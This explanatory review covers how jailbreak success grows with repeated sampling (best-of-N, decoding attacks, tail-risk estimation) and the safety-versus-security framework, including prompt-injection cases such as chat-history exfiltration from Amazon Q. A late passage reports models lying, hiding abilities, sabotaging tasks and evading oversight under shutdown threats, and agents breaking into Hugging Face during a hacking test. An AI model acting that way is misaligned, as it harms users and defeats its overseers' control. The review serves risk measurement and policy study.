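The formula assumes that attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success, but that chance varies a great deal between requests. The table compares two invented models that both score 2% on a test with one reply per request. The first gives harmful answers 2% of the time on every request. The second gives them 4% of the time on half the requests and never on the rest.

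| Attempts per request | 2% on every request | 4% on half, 0% on the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 16.8% |
| 49 | 62.8% | 43.2% |
| 98 | 86.2% | 49.1% |
| 392 | over 99.9% | 50.0% |

Results for commercial models look more like the right-hand column. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. One strong attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred 63%. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, ten attempts would have succeeded 38% of the time and a hundred about 99%.

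Attempts are not independent when they are copies of each other. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for this by counting the distinct replies to each request and dividing by the number of attempts. A value near 1 means the attempts differed.

An attacker also has to recognise a useful answer. At p = 0.02, they would read 50 replies on average to reach the first harmful one. They can judge an insult or a false news story at a glance, but if they want technical instructions in a field they don't know, they may be unable to tell correct answers from confident mistakes, and more attempts produce more of both. In the Princeton experiment, one model picked the worst of the 392 replies and another decided whether it was harmful.

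### How much of the 2023 result came from repetition

In the Microsoft paper *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the decoding settings from the effect of asking many times. For both Llama 2 Chat models, they drew 49 replies to each of the 100 MaliciousInstruct requests under each of the 49 decoding strategies, so they could compare one reply with the worst of 49 at the same setting.

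The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the rate for the worst of 49 replies climbed as the temperature, top-k or top-p rose. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model at a low temperature always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80. The success rate is then 20% for either one reply or 49. If a higher temperature gave every request a 20% chance, the rate for a single reply would still be 20%, but at least one of 49 replies would comply with nearly every request. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version, in which higher temperatures lowered the chance of success on many requests and raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above zero.

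They conclude that the settings alone did not make the models more vulnerable, but that random settings combined with many draws did. This partly contradicts the Princeton team's reading. The difference matters little to an attacker, who can do both, but it matters more for the claim that the decoding attack beat the GCG text attack. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the reported success rates were 89% for the decoding attack and 31% for GCG, but the decoding attack had 392 attempts per request and GCG had one.

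Other attacks also look less impressive next to plain repetition. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks and sent each one, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks reached 88%, and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges. Some of the 160 requests were harmless questions that a model should answer, so 83% overstates the danger, but the jailbreaks were tested on the same requests.

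Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, divided a fixed amount of computation between improving a prompt and sampling more replies to it. Adding this sampling to existing attacks raised their success rates by up to 37%. They also found that many common ways of optimising a prompt hardly changed how harmful the replies were.

An attacker who has a model's weights doesn't need to keep sampling until it gives a harmful answer. In *Jailbreak Open-Sourced Large Language Models via Enforced Decoding*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2024) interfered directly with the generation process of four open models and obtained harmful text and private data without heavy computation or carefully written prompts.

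### Success against the number of attempts

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how often repeated attempts succeed against hosted models. Their program made small random changes to the surface of a request, sent it, had a model judge the reply, and repeated this up to 10,000 times. They used 159 harmful requests and checked by hand every reply that the judge flagged. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered attempt worked on 0.6% of the requests, 100 altered attempts worked on 41%, and 10,000 worked on 78%.

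With 500 attempts, altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as unaltered ones on three commercial models. The alterations also made the temperature less important. Setting it to 0 lowered the final success rates on text models by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points. But few of the successful prompts were reliable jailbreaks. When the researchers sent the successful text prompts again, only about 30% of the replies were harmful.

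Hughes and colleagues fitted the growth with a power law, where ASR is the attack success rate and a and b are constants for each model:

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

The two Claude figures above give b ≈ 0.28, which implies a success rate of about 62% at 1,000 attempts. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, the researchers predicted the success rates for text at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, though their predictions tended to be too low where the true rate was high.

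Such a curve can arise when some requests are more likely to succeed than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that the chances of success vary across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of requests for which every attempt fails then shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on how many requests have chances close to zero. If α is 0.5, an attacker needs 100 times as many attempts to cut that share to a tenth. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the data follow a clean power law. It also attributes the faster growth reported at large N to researchers' use of small sets of requests. Forecasts far beyond the tested range are therefore uncertain.

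### Newer open models

Howard and colleagues drew ten replies to each request, while Angell, Singhal and colleagues drew 10,000 in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). The 2026 study sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five open models with safety training. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One reply, most probable tokens | 10,000 replies, temperature 1.0 |
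|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of the five models look almost equally safe in the middle column but very different in the last. The ranking can even reverse. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B until about 1,000 replies per request, and to more requests after that.

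Rewording a request can also change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request, none intended as a jailbreak. For one request about spreading prejudice, the most effective paraphrase raised Phi-4's estimated chance of answering harmfully from about one in a million to 19%.

The effect of temperature alone is less consistent. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) reports that attacks on most of the open models it covers succeeded more often as the temperature rose from 0 to 1.0. But most attacks on Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 8B already succeeded at a temperature of 0. The rate for the 32B model barely moved, from 88.5% to 89.1%, and the rate for the 8B model fell from 86.7% to 84.2%.

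### Whether the successes are real

The obvious reply to all of this is that some sampled "successes" are gibberish or harmless, and that drawing more replies produces more of them. The evidence supports it in part. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, asked Llama 2 7B Chat 50 harmful requests 100 times each, unchanged. They set the temperature to 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. How many requests the model failed on depended on how they counted:

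| How the researchers counted a success | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| No stock refusal phrase in the reply | 100% |
| The Princeton team's classifier | 80% |
| A stricter judge, which also scored how specific and convincing the reply was | 50% |
| Informal reading by one of the researchers | about 42% |

Some replies that passed the looser checks were incoherent text containing words from the request, so reading the replies ruled out more than half of the apparent successes under the loosest rule. The remaining success rate of 42% is still far higher than with one reply per request, when none of the 50 requests succeeded under any of the three automatic methods. The 42% figure comes from a subjective check, but that check largely agreed with the stricter judge.

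The judge's errors accumulate in the same way as harmful replies. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would be excellent in a test with one reply per request, but in a test with 10,000 replies per request it has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm on each request. Angell and colleagues used an automatic judge and acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, so the figures in their last column are probably too high.

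The number of attempts can also reverse a comparison between attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna. One that rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 replies, and one that uses a fictional scenario succeeded on 32% with one reply. When both were allowed five replies, the rewriting attack dropped to 16% and the fictional scenario rose to 66%. The rewriting attack also started from one point instead of five, so having fewer replies may not explain the whole drop.

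### Estimating rare answers without waiting for them

A developer who wanted to measure a one-in-10,000 chance by asking would need far more than 10,000 replies for each request. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model, by shifting its internal numbers, so that it gives harmful answers often. They draw replies from the copy and weight each harmful one by how much less probable it is in the original:

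estimated chance = average of h(x) · p(x) / q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if the reply x is harmful and 0 if not, p(x) is the probability of x in the original model, and q(x) is its probability in the copy. If 250 of 500 replies from the copy are harmful, and each is 5,000 times less probable in the original, the estimate is 250 × (1/5,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It works only with access to the weights.

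In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, forecast how likely the worst request is to draw a harmful answer once a model receives many more requests than were tested. They estimate the chance of a harmful answer for each test request and extrapolate from the ten highest. They assume that the negative logarithm of the highest chance shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the highest chance is 10^−6 among 100 requests and 10^−4 among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4 in size, so the forecast is about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, among 10,000 requests and 10^−1.8, or 1.7%, among 100,000.

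Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer. The researchers also assumed that future requests would resemble the test requests, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt.

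Rare harmful answers matter even if nobody is attacking the model. If a model receives a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it will give one harmful answer a day on average.

### Reporting more than one number

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, proposed replacing the single success rate with measures that hold with high probability for a model's whole range of outputs. They had found that tests based on one fixed reply wrongly indicated successful alignment. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) makes a similar case for attack settings. The best single setting fails on some requests where other settings succeed, so a developer who defends only against that setting remains vulnerable to the others. In Larsen's test of four open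 models, relying on a single reply put 7.6% of requests in the wrong class.

VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared the safety documents of four companies up to May 2026 and found that only Anthropic's showed how the success of prompt injection grows with more attempts. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, and Google and Meta published no such breakdown. VentureBeat also reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. An attack on a version that operates a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. With extra safeguards, the rate at 200 attempts was 57.1%.

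Newer models do better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. On the same benchmark, the rates within 15 attempts were 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark. The attacks were instructions hidden in web pages and files, so these rates don't show how often the same models would answer a plainly harmful request that a user sends 15 times.

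## The case for managing safety and security together, May 2024

Testing a model with one reply per request shows a developer how it treats ordinary users, but not what an attacker can get by generating several hundred replies and keeping the worst. In May 2024, 25 researchers led by Xiangyu Qi, who worked on the image attack, and Yangsibo Huang, who worked on the decoding attack, argued that this difference between ordinary use and attack matters throughout AI risk management. Their paper reports no experiments. It defines AI safety and AI security, which engineers and policymakers had used inconsistently, and argues that anyone who manages AI risks has to plan for both.

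Qi, Huang and colleagues separate the two along four dimensions:

| Dimension | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Object of protection | The world, from harm that the AI system does | The AI system, from people who want to subvert it |
| Threat model | Nobody is trying to cause a failure | An attacker is trying, and adapts |
| Problem framing | Lower the average loss in expected conditions | Lower the worst loss an attacker can cause |
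| Governance and liability | Standards and procedures against accidents | Screening, locks and guards; the attacker's act may shift blame away from the developer |

### What each one protects

Under safety, the team lists problems that arise when nobody means any harm. A model may meet conditions its training data did not cover, or confidently state a falsehood. People may trust it too much, as two American lawyers did when they submitted court citations that ChatGPT had invented. The team also includes refusing harmful requests under safety, as part of alignment.

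For security, the team borrows three properties from information security. Confidentiality means keeping secrets, such as private training data, system prompts and users' conversations, from people who have no right to them. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that instructions hidden in other material could make Amazon's Q assistant produce a link that, when clicked, sent the user's chat history to an attacker. Integrity means that the system does its job free of unauthorised manipulation, which attackers can attempt by altering road signs or poisoning training data. Availability means that the system works when people need it. An attacker can undermine it with a flood of requests or with inputs designed to use as much energy as possible.

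A jailbreak is both a safety and a security problem. The refusal it defeats is a safety measure, and defeating it is a breach of integrity. The team concludes that security can be a precondition for safety, since a determined attacker can disable an unprotected safety measure.

Security also differs from safety because attackers adapt. Snow on a stop sign can make a road-sign classifier fail, and so can a specially computed poster. Engineers can train the classifier on many photos of snowy signs, and the snow will not change in response. If they train it on the poster, the attacker will look for a new pattern that the improved classifier still misreads.

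### Average loss and worst loss

Write L(θ, x) for the loss, or harm, when a system with weights θ receives the input x. Safety work usually assumes a fixed distribution D of inputs, the conditions that the system will meet in ordinary use, and looks for the weights with the lowest average loss:

min over θ of the average over x from D of L(θ, x)

A security engineer considers the set A of inputs that an attacker could supply, and tries to reduce the harm from the worst of them:

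min over θ of [ max over x in A of L(θ, x) ]

The second formula ignores how often an input occurs in ordinary use. Qi, Huang and colleagues give the example of a fault that people trigger by accident one time in a million, but that an attacker who controls the route to it can trigger every time.

In an invented comparison, a company must choose between two versions of a system. Losses run from 0 to 100.

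| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs that trigger a fault | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Loss when the fault occurs | 100 | 1 |
| Average loss | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Worst loss an attacker can cause | 100 | 1 |

On average loss, version 1 is ten times better. If someone is likely to attack the system, version 2 is 100 times better.

The example depends on the attacker controlling the route. An attacker who could only repeat a request would need about 693,000 independent attempts for a 50% chance of hitting a one-in-a-million fault. The image attack is closer to what the team describes. Almost no ordinary photograph contains the pattern that jailbreaks MiniGPT-4, so testing on ordinary photographs would almost never reveal the weakness, but an attacker can compute the pattern once and send it with every request.

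Alignment training follows the first formula, because it lowers the average loss on a fixed set of example requests. This approach can make a model resistant to ordinary variation. The team's example is CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. Its training on a huge range of web data probably explains much of its resistance to common changes in its inputs. But this kind of training does not prepare a model for inputs designed to defeat it.

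The team also argues that security tests give a more binary result than safety tests, because one successful adaptive attack discredits most of what a defence claimed. This fits the failed defences for image classifiers, but it fits hosted chatbots less well. An attack success rate of 2% within 15 attempts is better than one of 20%, and a company can watch for customers who keep trying attacks. Even min-max training, the team's standard example of a security objective, averages over pictures and takes the worst case only for each picture.

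### Evidence from other fields

Qi, Huang and colleagues draw their evidence from institutions that already treat safety and security separately. In aviation, safety officials enforce standards for aircraft and procedures for flying them, while security officials screen passengers and reinforce cockpit doors, and the two jobs need different experts. The team answers the objection that AI is too unlike aviation by citing the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for managing AI risk, which advises learning from transport and healthcare.

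US government research funding followed a similar division. The National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems covered reliability under human error and resilience to rare extreme events, but expressly excluded research on securing such systems against adversaries. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the American military, supported that research through a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception. The existence of separate programmes does not prove that the split did any damage.

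Medical devices supply better evidence, because a general duty to manage risk was not enough to make their manufacturers plan for hackers. The US Food and Drug Administration already required manufacturers to manage safety risks, but in 2014 it still had to issue guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity. In 2022 Congress passed a law that required them to do so.

In the nuclear example, American officials considering what technology to share with other countries often found safety technology easier to hand over than security technology, because explaining security measures could expose weaknesses in their own. They therefore had to specify which of the two they meant. Translation made this harder, since Chinese and Russian each use a single word, *anquan* and *bezopasnost*, for both. The team fears a similar confusion if the United States proposes an "AI safety" agreement that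 covers attackers while other governments expect it to cover only accidents. The reverse could also happen, because a negotiator whose language has one word for both may assume that security is included.

The team's last piece of evidence is that Meta's report on Llama 2 uses "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, always in a general sense. Qi, Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that developers neglected security thinking. The difference may partly reflect word choice, since Meta had people provoke bad answers from Llama 2 and used the results in its safety training. The decoding attack is stronger evidence of this neglect, since a security tester would have varied the settings that Meta kept fixed.

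Liability also differs. If a company releases a model with no guardrails and somebody is harmed, an American court could, with some caveats, find the company liable. If the company followed best practice and a user bypassed the guardrails, a court might decide that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm. The company could also argue that the industry has no settled practice for stopping such attacks. Developers may therefore have a weaker legal reason to invest in security than in safety, at least until courts or regulators agree on what reasonable protection is.

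### Malicious use and AI-generated content

The team uses two case studies to argue for managing safety and security risks together. The first is about malicious use. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, which stops people who ask plainly and give up when refused. Someone determined to misuse a model will look for a way past the refusal, so developers also have to make refusals hard to bypass.

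Early red-teaming of language models, in which developers attack their own systems to find faults, seldom included the attacks that security researchers commonly consider. Qi, Huang and colleagues ask testers to state their threat model. A company that sends a chatbot 500 plainly worded harmful requests has tested it only against casual misuse, and should not claim more in its report.

The second case is labelling text and pictures made by AI. People who see a label know that they are dealing with a machine, and labelling can slow the spread of spam and misinformation. A developer can disclose the use of AI openly, as with ChatGPT, or add a watermark, a hidden pattern that a program can detect. In text, the pattern can be in the model's choice of words. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI supported marking synthetic content.

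A watermark works well when nobody tries to remove it. But in theory, every watermarked text has an equivalent with the same meaning and no watermark, and an attacker who knows enough about the system can find one. In the team's view, policymakers write rules that suit the safety goal and then expect them to solve the security problem too. A labelling law may help most readers most of the time and still fail against a propagandist who rewrites the text. Lawmakers need to say which goal the law is meant to serve, because if they judge it by whether it stops propagandists, they may discard a useful law.

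### Where the aims clash

Watermarking doesn't require giving up ordinary performance, since a mark that attackers can remove still helps when nobody attacks. Other measures against attackers do make ordinary performance worse, and the team's main example is adversarial training. The robust network that Mądry and colleagues trained made more than twice as many mistakes on unaltered pictures as the ordinary one. A car with such a network would resist altered signs better but misread normal ones more often. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer, has the same drawback. Qi, Huang and colleagues also cite work that found a conflict between resistance to attacks and resistance to natural changes in the data.

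The best choice depends on how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. The team says that where a failure would be catastrophic, developers need security that limits the harm even in the worst case. It offers no method for weighing a small loss of everyday accuracy against a rare attack, and the two formulas cannot be used for this because neither includes the probability of an attack.

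An organisation that focuses too much on strong attackers may reject cheap measures that would prevent many accidents, because a determined attacker could bypass them. One that focuses too much on accidents may overlook how an attacker could cause large-scale harm.

Some writers suspect a deeper conflict, in which alignment itself helps attackers. *The AI Alignment Paradox*, an opinion article, argues that a better-aligned model is easier to misalign, for instance by changing the numbers inside it while it runs so that an innocent prompt gets a harmful answer. Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that if AI agents built on language models are easier to align with human wishes, they are also easier for malicious people to control. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, gives reasons to doubt that progress on alignment makes the world less safe overall.

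The Llama 2 results support the doubters, at least for refusals. Anyone could already download the base model, which often answered harmful requests without an attack, so an attacker gained little by breaking the chat version. Alignment still protected everyone else from the base model's harmful behaviour.

### Whether a jailbreak does any harm

Sceptics say that jailbreaks matter little because a chatbot that agrees to explain a crime may give only vague advice that anyone could find elsewhere. The evidence partly supports them, since many replies that automated judges mark as harmful turn out to be useless.

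The framework's reply is that a jailbreak is a security failure whatever the answer contains. The guardrail is meant to stop the model from carrying out certain requests. If an attacker can make the model carry them out, the guardrail has lost its integrity, just as a lock has failed if a burglar gets past it, even if the room is empty. The same weakness would do more damage in a model that gave better answers, and a developer who waits until then to fix it will have to do so under pressure.

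This shows that something has failed, but a security engineer would still ask how much the failure exposes before deciding how urgently to repair it. The reply also doesn't cover every kind of request. AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* points out that some material, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse images, is harmful regardless of what anyone does with it, so the quality of the answer doesn't matter for those requests.

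The strongest challenge came from *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, a 2023 essay that the team cites. It was written by Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, one of whom also signed the 2024 paper. They distinguish accidental from intentional harms in much the same way as the 2024 paper but reach a different conclusion. They credit training from human feedback with making ChatGPT possible as a consumer product, because earlier models repeated offensive stereotypes with little prompting. But they consider alignment pointless against attackers who can write code or have even a small budget. A government can train its own model, and a scammer can pay someone to fine-tune the refusals out of an open one. The open models already released are good enough for scams and disinformation. They conclude that society should assume attackers will have unaligned models and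 defend the targets, such as social media and software.

That leaves casual users, who might for example use a chatbot to bully a classmate. They use finished products, which companies can defend in other ways. Narayanan and colleagues note that most chatbots do not let users change the temperature, which rules out much of the decoding attack. Companies can also scan for strings of nonsense characters and block the accounts that send them. Narayanan and colleagues compare chatbot guardrails to content moderation on social media, where single failures usually do little damage.

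They make an exception for models with access to personal data. If an assistant reads a user's email, an attacker may be able to steal the user's data by sending a message with hidden instructions. In such cases they accept the comparison with software security and strongly doubt that alignment can serve as the main defence.

The disagreement is narrower than the essay's title suggests. Both papers accept that alignment alone cannot stop determined attackers. They differ on whether it is worth strengthening refusals against them, which depends largely on what other models an attacker can get. If a freely available model is nearly as good as the guarded one, stronger refusals only send the attacker elsewhere. If the guarded model can do something dangerous that no open model can, its refusals may be one of the few obstacles left, and the team's case for protecting them is much stronger. The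 essay treats that advantage as temporary because the cost of training a model keeps falling.

### The 2023 warning about writing one method into law

The argument had begun a year earlier in the image paper. Qi and colleagues pointed out there that researchers had not solved adversarial examples after a decade of work, and asked how anyone could align a model in a hostile environment without solving them. They applied this argument to the EU's AI Act, which was still under negotiation.

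The text they objected to was by Kai Zenner, the parliamentary adviser who had suggested that the act could standardise methods such as training from human feedback. He called this the best available method for improving datasets and tackling unfair bias and copyright infringement. He also said that alternatives such as Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from written principles, needed more research and funding. He complained that the draft's obligations were too vague.

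Such training does not stop attacks through images, as Qi and colleagues objected, so a law that named the method could have let companies comply without protecting the new kind of input. Their warning was sound, but Zenner's proposal was somewhat different. The passage they quoted was about bias and copyright problems, which a developer can reduce without considering attackers. In the 2024 paper's terms, they raised a security objection to a safety measure. Elsewhere in his article, *A law for foundation models*, Zenner lists floods of sophisticated disinformation among the dangers, so he had also considered malicious users.

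The flexible rules they wanted instead have a drawback, as the liability example shows. If nobody has settled what good practice is, a company can argue that it met a reasonable standard whatever it did. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, leaves the choice of method open. According to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024), it requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce risks, report incidents and provide cybersecurity. These requirements cover both accidents and attacks.

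### How clean the line is

Qi, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they divide threat models into adversarial and non-adversarial for convenience. Their counterexample is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users soon got it to post offensive messages. People sometimes feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun. They differ from ordinary customers, but they lack the persistence that the worst-case formula assumes.

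The Princeton attacks also blur the line between safety and security. Fine-tuning a model or raising its temperature can weaken its refusals by accident, and an attacker can do either on purpose. The developer has the same fault to fix in both cases. Classifying it as a safety or security problem would do little to help them fix it, but comparing its effects with and without an attacker would help them judge how urgent the fix is.

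Safety can also be concerned with extremes rather than averages. The National Science Foundation's programme listed resilience to rare extreme events as a safety goal, and the team acknowledges that unforeseen disasters can upset probability estimates. An engineer who designs a bridge for the worst flood in a century, for example, is guarding against an extreme event that no adversary causes.

The framework is hardest to apply when the AI system itself behaves like an adversary. In 2024 the team placed the loss of control over autonomous systems under safety and called such risks speculative. Since then, researchers have recorded advanced models lying, hiding their abilities or sabotaging tasks, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Many of the most worrying examples come from staged experiments, in which researchers give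 a model a goal and then threaten to shut it down or give it a chance to evade oversight. No outsider is attacking in these tests, so under the team's threat model they concern safety. But a model that looks for gaps in its supervision will find the weakest point, and its average behavior under ordinary conditions reveals little about that. Evaluating this safety risk therefore requires the worst-case analysis used in security.

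In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The incident involved both security and safety, since it was a break-in for Hugging Face and a test that went wrong for OpenAI. One way to handle such an event is to judge it by its result, regardless of intent, as the EU's AI Act does when it defines a serious incident. Under the act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* finds that only harm to property or the environment could plausibly apply to the Hugging Face case. It adds that lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems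 and did not adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models.

Defining an incident by its result spares regulators from deciding whether it was an accident or an attack. It would also leave out most jailbreaks, since a broken guardrail that has produced only naive answers has not yet killed anyone or damaged anything.

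## How governments and critics have drawn the line since 2024

In the first half of 2025, the British and American governments both removed "safety" from the names of their AI testing institutes. They cited crime, national security and economic growth as reasons. Neither government mentioned the Princeton paper in its announcement, and neither change is known to result from it.

### The British institute

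Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference. His department's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the risks the institute will study: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office.

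The government presented the new name as a clearer description of what the institute already did. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. eWeek, a technology news site, called the renaming a significant departure because the institute's stated goal in November 2023 had been to explore all the risks, including social harms.

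The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published the main objection the same day in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). It pointed out that every harm on the new list has a clear perpetrator, so the list leaves out systems that fail without anyone misusing them. It mentioned AI in water management, electricity grids and financial markets, and models that had already deceived people or resisted being shut down. It argued that studying only misuse was like worrying about who is flying an aeroplane and ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe.

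Kyle partly answered this ten days later in a written statement, published as the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He said risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them. Loss of control therefore stayed within the remit, though Kyle gave it one general paragraph and described the work on crime in detail. Bias was now outside the remit, though accounts differ on whether it had ever been included. Kyle said other parts of his department handled it.

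The new name misled some readers about the institute's scope. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* describes it as now dedicated to countering AI cyber threats, which is narrower than either of Kyle's statements. AI Now, a research institute that studies the social effects of AI, objected that the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory was a turn towards military uses of AI, and warned that weaknesses in the AI systems themselves could threaten national security.

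Much of the institute's work is not security in the Princeton sense. Under the framework's first dimension, what needs protecting, a model that helps someone make a chemical weapon is a safety problem because it harms the world. Under the second, the threat model, it is closer to a security problem because a malicious person is involved. In the British name, "security" mostly means the security of the country and its citizens. In 2024, Qi and colleagues noted that the institute's definitions of safety and security, published under its old name, were compatible with their own.

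### The American institute, renamed twice

The scope of the US AI Safety Institute, which was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was in dispute before the institute was renamed. According to Qi and colleagues, members of a panel convened by the National AI Advisory Committee disagreed over whether a wider definition of AI safety threatened the institute's work or was necessary to do it properly.

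On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the center would write guidelines for securing AI systems, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and test for capabilities that might threaten national security. It would also compare American and foreign systems, look for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems, and represent American interests against foreign regulation.

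The word "safety" appears in the statement only as part of the old name. The instruction that tests should focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, matters more for the scope. In 2024 the Princeton-led team called loss of control speculative, so a tester who followed this wording could have left it out of the tests.

Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece that Harvard's Kennedy School republished, called the change a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition. But *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie's statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented it as the same core mission under a new name.

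On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The new term covers the same technologies as the old one, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order led to the second renaming, in which CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

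By November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked its staff to report to it informally. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argued that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for secrecy, and that this overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

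Toh objects that the public may lose access to safety findings if a government files all its testing under security. As with nuclear technology, governments can share safety findings more easily than security findings, because the results of a test that finds a way to break a model may help an attacker.

### Guidance that keeps both words

NIST's main guidance on AI, its 2023 risk management framework, treats safety and security as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system. But in slides for a January 2026 workshop, NIST (2026) listed the framework as part of its cybersecurity-focused work, alongside a classification of attacks on machine learning and a set of security controls for AI systems.

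The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its "Safety and Security" chapter, published in July 2025, applies to models that pose systemic risk. Companies that follow it are expected to adopt safety mitigations, such as training a model to refuse, and security mitigations, mainly to prevent theft of the model's weights. The chapter treats resistance to jailbreaks as part of the safety mitigations.

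Developers' frameworks from the same year divide the work similarly. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had one set of safeguards against malicious users, another against a misaligned model, and separate security controls. Anthropic's policy at the time had a deployment standard covering misuse and a security standard covering theft of the model weights.

These documents cover both attackers and accidents, as the Princeton team wanted, but they use "security" more narrowly. The 2024 paper treats a jailbreak as a security failure, but under the European code it shows that a safety mitigation was too weak. The difference in labels does little harm as long as somebody tests the mitigation against attackers.

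### Rival definitions

The simplest alternative to the Princeton framework sorts risks by intent. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) define safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as withstanding intentional attacks. They use two ways of checking a message to illustrate the difference and show why each aim needs its own tools.

Suppose Alice sends Bob the number 250 and, as a safety measure, adds the sum of its digits, 7. If noise on the line turns 250 into 260, the digits add up to 8 and Bob notices. But if Eve changes the number to 950 and the sum to 14, Bob finds nothing wrong. To stop Eve, Alice needs a security measure, a check that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob, so that Eve cannot work out the right value for the altered message.

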